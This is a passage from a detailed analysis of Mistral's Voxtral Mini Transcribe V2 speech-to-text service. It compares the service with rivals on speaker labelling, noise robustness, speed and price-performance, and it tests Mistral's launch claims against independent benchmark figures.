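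The index ignores "uh" and "um" but counts "mm-hmm", which makes sense because "mm-hmm" can be an answer. It doesn't penalize words the service invents, because it checks only the words people said. WDER also depends partly on timing. For each word, the scoring program looks up which speaker the service labeled at that moment, so a service with badly misplaced timestamps could score worse even if its labels are right.

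V2 should qualify for the index, because it covers hosted services that return speaker labels, but a score for it is hard to find. In late November, the summary table on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard listed V2's word error rate, speed and price but had no column for speaker labels. Mistral's own October figure is therefore the main evidence on how well V2 tells speakers apart.

### How rivals cope with noise and distance

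The Foyer study of September 2026 shows that conditions can quickly ruin a labelled transcript, though it did not test V2 or any other Mistral model. Vispute and colleagues compared services from ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Deepgram, OpenAI and pyannoteAI with two openly available systems and Foyer's own product, ThyVoice.

The researchers mainly used 129 office meetings from the NOTSOFAR collection, each with three to seven people, totalling just over 13 hours. They used one recording per meeting, from a device in the room, and called this condition "clean", although people talked over each other for about 30% of the speech. They then made a second version of every meeting by adding room noise, muffled background talk, and sounds such as typing and closing doors. For a third test, they used distant-microphone recordings of two dinner parties from another collection, CHiME-6, with four guests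 at each.

The table gives results for three of the services. Each cell lists the word error rate, then cpWER.

| Service | Office meetings | Same meetings with added noise | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 30.4% / 33.6% | 35.8% / 43.6% | 35.0% / 44.3% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 31.9% / 37.2% | 39.7% / 51.4% | 39.9% / 63.8% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 31.7% / 55.1% | 50.3% / 74.1% | 82.6% / 88.9% |

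On the office meetings, the three services have almost the same word error rate, but Nova-3's cpWER is 18 points worse than Universal-3 Pro's and more than 21 points worse than Scribe v2's. Most of that difference must come from words assigned to the wrong speaker.

All three word error rates are also far above the 2–5% that these services score on AA-WER. Part of the increase is an artefact of the scoring. When two people talk at once, their words can be correctly transcribed in more than one order, but ordinary word error rate is calculated against only one. Distance and overlapping speech probably account for most of the rest.

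Nova-3's word error rate rose from 31.7% on the office meetings to 82.6% at the dinner parties. Noise accounts for only part of that increase, because the dinner parties also have different people, rooms and conversations. The middle column is a fairer measure of noise because only the background changed. There, Nova-3's error rate rose by 18.6 points and Scribe v2's by 5.4. At the dinner parties, Nova-3 mostly failed by leaving words out, dropping 79% of them. An almost empty transcript is easier to notice than wrong names in a full one.

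Noise also made the services less accurate at counting speakers. Nova-3 found the right number of speakers in 53% of the original meetings and 22% of the noisy ones. Universal-3 Pro fell from 73% to 54%, and Scribe v2 from 63% to 54%. With noise, more than a third of Nova-3's speaker labels covered more than one person.

V2 could resemble either Scribe v2 or Nova-3 in this respect. Its 30.9% error rate in Mistral's October test can't be compared with the figures in the table because the recordings were different. Scribe v2's error rate was 23.0% in Mistral's test and between 33.6% and 44.3% in Foyer's, so Foyer's audio was evidently harder, and V2's error rate on it would probably have been well above 30.9%.

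The researchers also ran all the office meetings through Scribe v2 three times to see how much its score varied between runs. Its cpWER ranged from 32.9% to 33.9%. A one-point difference between services on a test like this could therefore be chance, but V2 trailed Scribe v2 by 7.9 points, which is much too large a gap to be chance.

Vispute and colleagues were most interested in whether a person keeps the same label from one meeting to the next. Ordinary services restart at "speaker 1" in every recording, so a company that wants to search a year of meetings for everything one manager promised needs an extra layer that recognizes voices. The researchers added pyannoteAI's voice recognition to each rival and scored the whole collection with one fixed label per person. They cut each dinner party into five-minute pieces to imitate a series of meetings. Scribe v2's error rate on the dinner parties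 rose from 44.3% to 74.2%, and the combined system assigned 27 identities to eight guests.

ThyVoice beat the other commercial systems on this last measure, with 55.2% on the dinner-party recordings. On the original office meetings its lead was narrow, at 34.9% against 36.1%, and one of the three Scribe v2 runs beat it. On plain cpWER, which only requires labels to be consistent within a single recording, Scribe v2 was more accurate than Foyer's own product in all three conditions.

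## Speed: the claim of three times ElevenLabs Scribe v2

V2 trails Scribe v2 on English words and speaker labels, so speed is one of the few measures on which Mistral could be ahead of ElevenLabs. In its February launch announcement, Mistral said V2 "processes audio approximately 3x faster" than Scribe v2. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis found V2 only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Measurements from February are hard to find, and either service may have changed since then.

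### From speed factor to waiting time

On 24 November, Artificial Analysis gave V2 a speed factor (audio length divided by response time) of 105.1, which means it transcribes an hour of audio in about 34 seconds. Scribe v2, at 85.5, takes about 42 seconds. It would take about 103 seconds if V2 were three times as fast.

Large differences in speed factor can mean small differences in waiting time. Raising the factor from 10 to 20 saves three minutes on an hour of audio, but raising it from 100 to 200 saves only 18 seconds.

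Streaming delay is a separate measure, the gap between speech and text while someone is still talking. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 0.14 seconds for Scribe v2 Realtime. Speed factor isn't useful for comparing live captions, because a streaming model can't finish before the speaker does, however fast its hardware.

Speed factor also doesn't show how much audio a customer can process at once. A company that sent V2 1,000 one-hour recordings, one after another, would wait about nine and a half hours. With ten requests running at a time, it would wait 57 minutes, if Mistral's servers maintained that speed. Scribe v2 would take 70 minutes with ten requests at a time, but 35 with twenty. So the number of simultaneous requests can matter more than the difference in speed between the two services.

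ElevenLabs sets that number according to the customer's subscription. AssemblyAI advertises no limit on its standard pay-as-you-go plans, and argues that the time needed to clear a large backlog depends on total throughput rather than on how fast any one file is processed. This argument suits AssemblyAI, whose Universal model is only about as fast as V2, but the arithmetic supports it.

### How Voxtral turns sound into text

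Mistral hasn't described V2's design in much detail. *Voxtral* describes the first generation's architecture, and Mistral said in December 2026 that the third generation follows the same one. V2 came between them, so it probably has the same three parts.

The first part is an audio encoder, which Mistral adapted from Whisper. It converts a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment into 50 sets of numbers for every second of sound. The encoder works on independent 30-second pieces of the recording, so a computer can process many of them at once.

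The adapter, a small network, then reduces the 50 sets per second to 12.5, so a 30-minute recording gives the language model 22,500 items to process instead of 90,000. When Mistral's researchers tested different rates, accuracy hardly fell at 25 or 12.5 sets per second, but at 6.25 the word error rate on French rose by more than a percentage point.

The language model then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can't write the end of a sentence before the beginning. It is also by far the largest part, with 3.6 billion of the 4.7 billion parameters in the first Voxtral Mini, compared with 640 million for the encoder. To transcribe an hour of ordinary speech in 34 seconds, V2 has to average more than 260 words a second.

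The first Voxtral could hold about 32,000 tokens at once, enough for 40 minutes of audio. V2 accepts three hours, which would take 135,000 tokens at the same rate, so Mistral either gave it a much longer context window or splits long recordings before transcribing them. If it splits them, it could transcribe the pieces in parallel, which would make V2 faster on long files.

### Decoders that don't wait for the last word

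The part of a speech model that writes the text is the decoder, and there are quicker kinds than a language model.

A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) decoder predicts a letter, a piece of a word or a blank for every slice of sound at once. It then merges the repeats and deletes the blanks, so "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". CTC is very fast because no prediction depends on another, but this also means the decoder can't use the word it has just written to help choose the next one.

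A transducer takes account of the text it has already produced, using a far smaller network than a language model. One version, the token-and-duration transducer (TDT), also predicts how many slices of sound it can skip, which saves steps.

Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare 86 speech recognition systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. They ran the open ones on the same type of Nvidia chip, feeding in up to 64 clips at once. The table gives some of their results for short English recordings, as of March 2026. "Speed" is hours of audio transcribed per hour of processing.

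| Model | Decoder | Word error rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Transformer (one token at a time) | 5.42% | 525 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 5.63% | 418 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | TDT | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | Language model | 6.62% | 54.1 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | CTC | 8.96% | 6,400 |

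These speeds measure how much audio one chip can process, with no internet connection involved, so they aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis' figures. They also don't cover closed services such as Scribe v2, which outsiders can't run on their own chips.

The most accurate models write one token at a time, unlike the fastest ones. The best transducer came tenth for accuracy and the best CTC model 34th. But faster models aren't always less accurate. Parakeet TDT made fewer errors than Voxtral Small and was more than 60 times as fast. Voxtral Small is a large model that can also answer questions about a recording, so a customer who only wants an English transcript is running a much larger model than they need.

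Voxtral's encoder may also slow it down. Among models that write one token at a time, Srivastav and colleagues found an average speed of 758 for those with an encoder based on the Conformer, a design made for speech, and 201 for those with Whisper's encoder.

The accuracy lost by using a fast decoder depends on the audio. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a blog post on the same project, reports that CTC and TDT decoders are 10 to 100 times as fast as language models, with "slightly higher error rates". On long recordings, Parakeet CTC was about 40 times as fast as Whisper Large v3 and had a word error rate of 6.68%, compared with Whisper's 6.43%. By March 2026 their error rates were 12.9% and 11.2%, so the gap had grown from a quarter of a percentage point to 1.7 points. This is probably because the later test included 159 hours of interviews recorded by sociolinguists, and informal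 speech is harder to transcribe than a prepared talk.

### Servers, file length and the network

The choice of decoder matters less to customers than to engineers, because the company hosting a fast model can easily run it slowly. On 24 November, the free model Whisper Large v3 had a speed factor of 288.9 at Together AI, 116.7 at fal.ai and 2.7 at Replicate. At those speeds, an hour of audio would take 12 seconds at Together AI and 22 minutes at Replicate.

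The speed of a company's service can also change a lot over time. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) reported a speed factor of about 276 for the new model. By late October the speed factor had fallen to 80, and it stayed there through November. Microsoft may have moved the model to fewer chips, or more customers may have started to share them. When a service is busy, a request can also wait in a queue before transcription starts.

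File length affects speed because every request involves some fixed delay, such as connecting to the server, which can be most of the wait on a short file. Superwhisper, a dictation app, tested Scribe v2 on short clips in August 2026 and got speeds of only 9 to 17 times real time, with a typical wait of 0.86 seconds. The first Voxtral also needed extra processing because it padded all audio to a multiple of 30 seconds, so its encoder did as much work on a 31-second voice message as on a full minute.

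Long files can be faster, especially with ElevenLabs. According to ElevenLabs' *Transcription*, the company's batch models split any recording of more than eight minutes and transcribe the parts at the same time:

Number of parts = the smaller of 4 and (length in seconds ÷ 480, rounded up)

Scribe v2 splits a 15-minute file into two parts and an hour-long file into four, and transcribes the parts in parallel. If each part ran as fast as an unsplit file, the speed factor would be about four times as high for an hour-long meeting as for a five-minute call.

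The customer's internet connection also affects the wait. An hour of uncompressed speech, at a quality suitable for transcription, is about 115 MB and takes 46 seconds to upload at 20 megabits a second. A compressed file of 29 MB takes 12 seconds. A small office would save more time by compressing its recordings than by switching from Scribe v2 to Voxtral V2. Artificial Analysis includes network delay in its measurements, but an office with a slow connection will wait longer than the measured times.

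### Testing the threefold claim

Artificial Analysis' leaderboard gives the median speed over the previous seven days. The table has its figures for 27 October, 17 November and 24 November 2026.

| Date | V2 | Scribe v2 | V2's speed relative to Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 84.8 | 69.5 | 1.2 times |
| 17 November | 86.2 | 52.8 | 1.6 times |
| 24 November | 105.1 | 85.5 | 1.2 times |

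Scribe v2's speed rose by 62% in one week, so the ratio on any single date isn't very reliable. But even Voxtral V2's best result, 105.1, is only about twice Scribe v2's worst, 52.8, so by the autumn the claim of three times the speed was wrong on this test.

Mistral's claim could still have been right in February. The closest evidence is from 2 April, when Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) described that Microsoft model as the fastest of the five most accurate, with a speed factor of about 69. Scribe v2 was among the five, so its speed factor can't have been much higher than that. If V2 ran at 85 in February, as it did in October, the claim would require Scribe v2 to have run at about 28, which is consistent with that limit.

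V2 could also have been faster at first, because a new service has few customers and its developer has good reason to give it plenty of computers for the launch. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 lost more than two thirds of its speed between June and October, and its successor seems to have slowed down too. In September, Microsoft AI cited Artificial Analysis' tests to claim that MAI-Transcribe-2 was seven times as fast as Scribe v2. By late October it was 4.4 times as fast. Its speed also fell from 10 times to about 6 times that of OpenAI's GPT Transcribe, and from 5 times to about 3.5 times that of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. All three rivals are unlikely to have sped up by similar proportions within two months, so Microsoft's model probably got slower. If V2 had started at 200 and slowed down in the same way, Mistral's claim would have been true at launch but out of date by summer.

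The length of the files Mistral used is another possible explanation. Its announcement gives no details of the test, but if Mistral timed both services on files of under eight minutes, ElevenLabs would not have split them. If V2 always runs at 84 and Scribe v2 runs at 28 on an unsplit file, V2 would be three times as fast on a five-minute call, as Mistral claims. On an hour-long meeting, however, Scribe v2 could reach 112 and be faster than V2.

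Artificial Analysis' methodology doesn't give the length of the recordings it uses for timing either, so part of the difference between its ratio and Mistral's could come from file length. The figures of 34 and 42 seconds for an hour of audio are correct only if both services keep the same speed factor on a file that long. Readers can test this for a couple of dollars by sending each service a five-minute file and an hour-long one at a few times of day. For those who plan to use speaker labels, the test will be more representative with labels turned on, because producing them may slow a service down.

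### Faster services than either

ElevenLabs was a convenient choice of rival for Mistral's speed claim. Mistral's launch announcement also named Deepgram Nova, but compared V2 with it only on accuracy. The table gives speed factors from 24 November for the services Mistral named, along with Microsoft's newer model and V2's replacement.

| Service | Speed factor | Time for an hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
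| Deepgram Nova-3 | 564.4 | 6 seconds |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 341.6 | 11 seconds |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 105.1 | 34 seconds |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 100.1 | 36 seconds |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 85.5 | 42 seconds |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 83.1 | 43 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 71.9 | 50 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.2 | 53 seconds |

Nova-3 is more than five times as fast as V2, and it was still more than four times as fast during a slow week in mid-November, when its speed factor dropped to 372.9. It is also less accurate, with a word error rate of 5.2% on AA-WER against V2's 3.6%, which fits the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy. MAI-Transcribe-2 is an exception, because it is about three times as fast as V2 and has a lower error rate, at 2.0%.

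V2's speed is very similar to that of several other services. In October and mid-November, AssemblyAI Universal was faster than V2, at about 102. Customers who move from V2 to Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 will wait nine seconds longer per hour of audio, which is unlikely to bother many of them.

### Who gains from the seconds saved

Most buyers of batch transcription wouldn't notice the difference in speed between V2 and Scribe v2. A call centre that records 1,000 hours a week and reads the transcripts the next morning could send V2 one file at a time and need less than ten hours of processing a week. Getting a transcript eight seconds sooner matters little to a court reporter who spends an afternoon correcting it. It also matters little to an archive, a researcher with a year of interviews, or anyone who runs transcription overnight.

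Speed matters more when someone is waiting for the transcript. A reporter on deadline who uploads an hour-long press conference would certainly prefer to wait 6 seconds rather than 34, and might accept Nova-3's extra errors to do so. The difference between V2 and Scribe v2 would be eight seconds.

A call centre might also want a summary of each call on the agent's screen before the next customer is connected. At the November speeds, transcribing a ten-minute call takes 5.7 seconds with V2, 7.0 with Scribe v2 and 1.1 with Nova-3, and the software then has to write the summary. Even if V2 were three times as fast as Scribe v2, it would save about 11 seconds per call. That could help an agent who takes calls back to back, but this is close to the best case for Mistral's claim. For a doctor who dictates a 20-second note, fixed delays such as connecting to the server would make up most of the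 wait with either service.

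## Value for money: price, errors and speed taken together

Mistral advertised V2 as having "the best price-performance of any transcription API", but by November 2026 that was wrong, at least for English. Some rivals beat V2 on price, others on accuracy or speed. A service can still offer the best combination without leading on any of the three, but three services were faster than V2, at least as accurate and no more expensive. Mistral's claim was easier to defend in February, though still too strong.

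### What "best" can mean

A ratio such as accuracy divided by price is a poor measure of "price-performance" because it gives too much weight to low prices. V2 has an error rate of 3.6%, which leaves 96.4 points of accuracy for $3.00 per 1,000 minutes, or 32 points per dollar. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash has an error rate of 13.5%, more than one word in eight, but it costs $1.51, so it scores 57. The ratio would make it nearly twice as good value as V2, and any free service infinitely good value.

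A better test is whether one service dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This test doesn't require putting a price on errors, because a buyer who cares only about those measures never has a reason to pick the dominated service.

A service is on the Pareto frontier if no rival is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Microsoft AI said that its MAI-Transcribe-2 "defines the Pareto Frontier" for accuracy and latency, but being on the frontier is an easy standard to meet. Of the 68 services that Artificial Analysis listed on 24 November, 12 were on the frontier for errors, speed and price. One was Reson8's Resonant-1, which costs $22.33 per 1,000 minutes, 13 times as much as MAI-Transcribe-2, and makes more errors. It is on the frontier only because it transcribes an hour of audio a quarter of a second faster.

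A service might be a terrible buy for nearly everyone even if no rival matches or beats it on price, errors and speed together. To be the best for every buyer, a service has to match or beat all the others on all three, and no service on the list does. Anyone who makes a narrower claim, for example that V2 is the best for call centres, has to say how much an error or a second of waiting costs.

### The figures of 24 November 2026

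| Service | Word error rate | Speed factor | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 341.6 | $1.67 |
| SpaceXAI Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.3% | 160.6 | $1.67 |
| Smallest AI Pulse | 3.3% | 236.8 | $3.00 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 3.6% | 105.1 | $3.00 |

Pulse, MAI-Transcribe-2 and Grok all dominate V2, meaning that each at least matches it on price, errors and speed and beats it on at least one. The evidence is weakest for Pulse, which charges the same price as V2 and leads on errors by only 0.3 points, a gap that could be chance. Its only clear advantage is speed. Artificial Analysis' table of 27 October listed Pulse at $5.00, more than V2, so Pulse had dominated V2 for a month at most. MAI-Transcribe-2 and Grok lead by wide margins on all three measures, and both already dominated V2 in October.

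Microsoft announced its price of $0.10 an hour as a limited-time offer until the end of the year. But it would have to raise that price by more than 80% before V2 became cheaper. Microsoft also charges $0.10 an hour for the next version, which its *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) introduced as a public preview on 3 December, without giving an end date for the price.

Small changes in speed can alter which services dominate V2. On 17 November, when V2's speed factor was 86.2, Artificial Analysis listed a fourth service that did so, Yoob ASR Pro v1, with an error rate of 3.0%, a speed factor of 89.9 and a price of $0.92. Gladia's Solaria-3 would have been another, but its speed factor was 0.6 too low. A week later V2's speed factor had risen to 105.1, higher than either service's on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google Gemini* page has a slightly newer version of the table, in which the same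 three services still dominate V2.

V2 compares better when speed is counted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview costs $1.10, about a third of V2's price, and has a slightly lower error rate. It fails to dominate V2 only because it takes 39 seconds to transcribe an hour of audio and V2 takes 34. Three services dominate V2 on all three measures, but the number rises to five for a buyer who doesn't care about a five-second difference, and to eight for one who doesn't care about speed at all.

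By the same test, V2 dominates only one of the five rivals that Mistral named at launch, GPT-4o mini Transcribe, which costs the same, makes more errors and is slower. Of the other four, AssemblyAI Universal and Gemini 2.5 Flash are cheaper than V2, Deepgram's Nova-3 is faster, and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 is more accurate.

### The field in February

Judging a claim from February only by services that came out later would be unfair. MAI-Transcribe-2 came out on 3 September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 hits near-top accuracy* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' first measurements of it from that day, including a speed of about 411 times real time. At least one service has therefore dominated V2 since early September, seven months after V2's launch.

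A complete table of errors, speeds and prices from February is hard to find. The closest source for prices is Trelis Research's *Speech-to-Text Model Comparison*, which was online by the end of that month. The table below combines its prices with English error rates from November, so that all the error rates come from the same version of the test. Using the older error rates assumes that the companies haven't changed the models much since.

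| Service | Price per minute, February | English error rate, November |
|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal | about $0.002 | 3.8% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.003 | 3.6% |
| Voxtral Small | $0.003 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | $0.003 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about $0.003 | 5.1% |
| Deepgram Nova | about $0.008 | 5.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | $0.010 | 2.2% |

Trelis also listed Mistral's first-generation Voxtral Mini Transcribe, at $0.001. V2 cost three times as much, although Mistral advertised it as having "the lowest price point". The older model was about as accurate in English but had no speaker labels.

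Some of Trelis' prices look too high for batch transcription. The $0.008 for Deepgram is close to its list price for streaming, and the $0.010 for Scribe v2 is close to what LiveKit charges for the streaming version. Even if the $0.010 is right, Voxtral V2 cost 30% as much as Scribe v2, not a fifth.

Trelis' accuracy column is misleading in V2's favour. It gives average error rates on FLEURS of about 4.0% for V2 and 4.9% for Scribe v2. The 4.0% is Mistral's average over ten languages, but the 4.9% is apparently the first Scribe's average over a harder set of nine. On those nine languages V2 averages 5.35%, which is worse than 4.9%. A buyer who used this table in February would have concluded that V2 beat ElevenLabs on both price and accuracy.

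Two weeks after the launch, Artificial Analysis published independent English results that put Scribe v2 first, with an error rate of 2.3%. According to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, the older Scribe v1 scored 3.2%, which is also better than Voxtral V2's 3.6% in November. The comparison probably favors Voxtral V2 slightly, because Artificial Analysis relaxed its scoring rules between the two results.

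These figures show no service that matched or beat V2 on price, accuracy and speed all at once in February. Voxtral Small came closest. If Trelis had its price right, it cost the same as V2 and made fewer errors in English, but it was slower. Artificial Analysis now lists it at $4.00 per 1,000 minutes, which would make it a third more expensive than V2. V2 was probably a sensible mid-priced choice at launch, especially for European languages, where it roughly matched the first Scribe on sentences read aloud. That isn't enough to support Mistral's "best of any" claim. Mistral would have had a strong case if V2 had matched Scribe v2 on quality while being faster and cheaper. In English it didn't match Scribe v2's quality, so V2's value depends on how much errors matter to the user.

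### What an error has to cost

At 9,000 words an hour, V2 makes about 324 errors and Scribe v2 about 198, a difference of 126. At the prices in Artificial Analysis' November table, Scribe v2 costs $0.04 more per hour. The extra cost is worth paying if:

cost of one error > difference in price ÷ difference in errors = $0.04 ÷ 126 ≈ $0.0003

That is three hundredths of a cent. If Scribe v2 cost five times as much as V2, as Mistral said, the price difference would be $0.72 an hour and the threshold about $0.006.

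In *Speech-to-text API pricing guide (2026)*, on AssemblyAI's blog, Foster (2026) writes that "accuracy differences become labor costs as soon as people review transcripts." The point suits AssemblyAI, which would rather sell its more expensive models, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. If a clerk earns $20 an hour and needs ten seconds to find and fix a mistake, each error costs 5.6 cents, which is about 175 times the first threshold and almost ten times the second.

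| Service | Fee per hour of audio | Errors | Cost of corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $0.10 | 180 | $10.00 | $10.10 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | $0.21 | 198 | $11.00 | $11.21 |
| Scribe v2 | $0.22 | 198 | $11.00 | $11.22 |
| Scribe v2 at five times V2's price | $0.90 | 198 | $11.00 | $11.90 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.18 | 324 | $18.00 | $18.18 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | $0.15 | 342 | $19.00 | $19.15 |
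| Deepgram Nova-3 | $0.26 | 468 | $26.00 | $26.26 |

V2's fee is 1% of the total cost of transcription and correction. Scribe v2's fee could rise to $7.18 an hour, 40 times V2's, before V2 became the cheaper option overall. Whether V2's fee is a fifth or four fifths of Scribe v2's therefore hardly matters to anyone who pays for corrections, since V2 costs them more in total even if Mistral was right about the price.

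The wage and the ten seconds are assumptions, but they would have to be very wrong to change the answer. At $20 an hour and the November prices, V2 is the better buy only if the clerk finds and fixes each mistake in less than about a twentieth of a second, which nobody can do. At the fivefold price, the threshold is one second. If the clerk earned much less and fixed each mistake in two seconds, V2 might be the better buy at the fivefold price, but not at the November prices.

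The more serious problem with the model is that most buyers don't correct every error, and many don't correct any.

### An archive that wants searchable recordings

An archive might want to search 10,000 hours of English interviews by keyword, without anyone reading the transcripts from start to finish. Transcription would cost $1,800 with V2 and $2,200 with Scribe v2, but V2's transcripts would contain about 1.26 million more errors.

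Nearly all of those errors are harmless, because they fall on words that nobody will search for or that the speaker repeats a minute later. The errors that matter are those that make a historian search for a name, find nothing and give up. If each such failure wastes an hour, worth $20, the extra $400 for Scribe v2 pays for itself once it prevents 20 of them. That could easily happen over the life of an archive, although Voxtral's custom vocabulary, which costs nothing extra, might prevent some of the failures.

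If errors do the archive almost no harm, it should buy something cheaper than V2, even though V2's low price ought to appeal most to this kind of buyer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview would do the job for $660 with about the same number of errors. Sending one file at a time, it would take four and a half days instead of four. An English-only model from Modulate, with an error rate of 4.2%, would cost $252. Foster similarly advises a company building podcast search to choose the lower-priced model, because search still works with some errors. In February, an archive that didn't need speaker labels could have used the first Voxtral Mini Transcribe for $600.

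V2 therefore suits neither buyers who mainly want a low price nor those who mainly want few errors. In November, MAI-Transcribe-2 was cheaper and made fewer errors, so V2 was not the best choice however much an error cost the buyer.

### A court or clinic that corrects its transcripts

The break-even calculation fits a court best, because somebody checks the whole record. The table above leaves out the time this person spends listening, which is at least an hour per hour of audio whichever service the court uses. Adding $20 for that time brings the totals to about $38 with V2 and $31 with Scribe v2. Scribe v2 still saves $7 per hour of audio, but the saving falls from 38% of the V2 total to 18%.

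V2's one real advantage for a court is that it accepts a three-hour hearing in a single request. Mistral describes V2's replacement, Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, as suitable for recordings of up to 60 minutes, so a clerk using it would have to cut the hearing into three parts and match the speaker labels between them. If this takes ten minutes, it costs $3.33, but the newer model's lower error rate saves about $21 in corrections over the three hours.

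In a clinic, getting a drug name wrong can cost far more than leaving out "the". If one error in 10,000 slips through and causes a $1,000 problem, it adds ten cents to the average cost of an error, nearly twice the cost of the clerk's time. This makes accuracy even more valuable and V2 even less attractive if the service with the fewest errors also makes the fewest dangerous ones. It may not, so the calculation is less reliable for a clinic.

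Mistral's new Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 costs $0.03 more per hour than the Mini version. Its error rate is 2.1%, compared with 2.2% for Mini, a difference too small for Artificial Analysis' test to detect reliably. On that test alone, the larger model is hardly worth the extra money. But Mistral's larger language models do better on medication names, and preventing one mix-up between two drugs would save enough to cover the extra charge for many hours of transcription.

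AssemblyAI sells a medical mode for much the same reason. With it, the company's newest model, AssemblyAI-STT-3.7, costs $0.36 an hour, twice as much as V2. In Foster's example, a healthcare practice with 5,000 hours of patient visits a month would pay $1,800 for the AssemblyAI service and $900 for V2. At 5.6 cents per correction, the more expensive service has to save only four corrections an hour to make up the difference. Even without the medical mode, the AssemblyAI model makes 99 fewer errors than V2 on ordinary English. Before paying for the medical mode, the practice should find out how many fewer errors it makes on drug names.

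### A multilingual call centre that needs speaker labels

A call centre with 10,000 hours of calls a month would pay $1,800 for V2 with speaker labels and $2,200 for Scribe v2. Foster prices the same volume at $2,300 with AssemblyAI-STT-3.7. Universal-2 with labels would be $1,700. (Foster lists a custom vocabulary for Universal-2 as included, not as a $0.05 extra. If that is right, Universal-2 undercuts V2 even with both features.)

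The English error rates used so far may be a poor guide to other languages. Srivastav and colleagues found that models covering many languages tend to lose some accuracy in each one, so a ranking in English can change in French or Hindi. On FLEURS, V2's error rate in French was 0.75 percentage points lower than the first Scribe's, or about 68 fewer errors per hour of speech. In Hindi, V2 made about 420 more errors per hour. If Scribe v2 is no better than the first version, V2 would be both cheaper and more accurate for a call centre with only French calls. If the centre took calls in both French and Hindi, V2 would still make fewer errors overall as long as no more than about one call in seven was in Hindi.

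That is the best case for V2 among these buyers, but V2's weaker speaker labelling undermines it. When Mistral counted wrong words and wrong speakers together, V2's error rate was 7.9 percentage points higher than Scribe v2's, or about 710 more errors in 9,000 words. The measure can count a misplaced word twice, so the number of affected words might be only half that, but 355 is still far more than the 68 that V2 saves in French. The gap could be much smaller for this call centre, because Mistral tested phone calls and meetings, none of them in French, and phone calls between two people are easier to label than meetings. However, it would have to shrink a lot to favour V2.

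Microsoft's services are again harder for V2 to match. MAI-Transcribe-2 would cost $1,000 a month at the promotional price. Microsoft lists speaker labels among its features with no surcharge, and the model covers 60 languages against V2's 13. Its lead also extends beyond English. In December Mistral compared services on FLEURS over 45 languages, and MAI-Transcribe-2 tied with Mistral's best new model and beat Scribe v2. Because Mistral ran the comparison, it is unlikely to be biased towards Microsoft. Microsoft says MAI-Transcribe-2.5 cuts the rate of words attributed to the wrong speaker by 66% in complex meetings compared with the previous version, but it is a preview, and a call centre may not want to depend on it.

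### Buyers with fewer options

Dominance only matters among services a buyer can use. Foster recommends starting with constraints, such as where the audio has to stay, and then comparing prices. A French hospital whose rules exclude American companies can't use MAI-Transcribe-2 or Grok.

This helps Mistral more than it helps V2. Gladia, another French company, sells Solaria-3 for $2.98 per 1,000 minutes, two cents less than V2. Solaria-3 has an error rate of 3.2% and takes five seconds longer than V2 on an hour of audio. Gladia also includes speaker labels on its self-service plan, so the two are nearly tied. Mistral's own third generation, which can run on servers in the EU or on the customer's own, makes 126 fewer errors per hour of English than V2 and costs three cents more.

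Switching also costs money, which can outweigh a small saving. A company that transcribes 1,000 hours a month and never corrects the transcripts would save $960 a year by moving from V2 to MAI-Transcribe-2 at the promotional price. A few days of an engineer's time would cost that much. But Mistral has deprecated V2, so its users will have to pay to switch anyway and can choose only which service to move to.

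## How prices and rivals changed after the launch

Customers leaving V2 have better choices than they had in February. ElevenLabs has halved the price of Scribe v2, and Microsoft sells a more accurate model than V2 for little more than half V2's price. No company appears to have named V2 as a reason for a price cut, although Mistral launched it with a promise of the lowest price on the market. Mistral's own transcription prices have gone up.

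### The argument that V2 forced prices down

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Transcription services are close substitutes, so buyers will take the cheaper of two similar ones.
2. Switching from one service to another is easy.
3. A company that loses customers to a cheaper rival has to cut its own price to win them back.

Conclusion: a cheap, accurate service like V2 forces prices down across the market.

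The third premise is the weakest, because a company can also improve its product without changing the price. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (18 September 2026) advertises a model twice as accurate as the previous one "at the same price".

An archive can treat two services with error rates of 3.6% and 3.8% as the same product, but a hospital that needs drug names spelled correctly can't assume they are equally good. For small customers, price may hardly matter. KIberblick's *Voxtral 3: EU-Transkription für Centbeträge* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, calculates that a team with ten one-hour meetings a week would pay Mistral about ten dollars a month. A rival that charged 20% less would save this team about two dollars a month. The article concludes that quality, data protection and the effort of running the service now decide the choice.

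Large customers care more about price, but they often negotiate privately, so published prices may not show where competition is strongest. Rising list prices would count against the argument that Mistral's launch pushed rivals' prices down, but falling ones wouldn't prove it, because better chips and software make transcription cheaper to provide whatever Mistral does.

### Mistral's own prices

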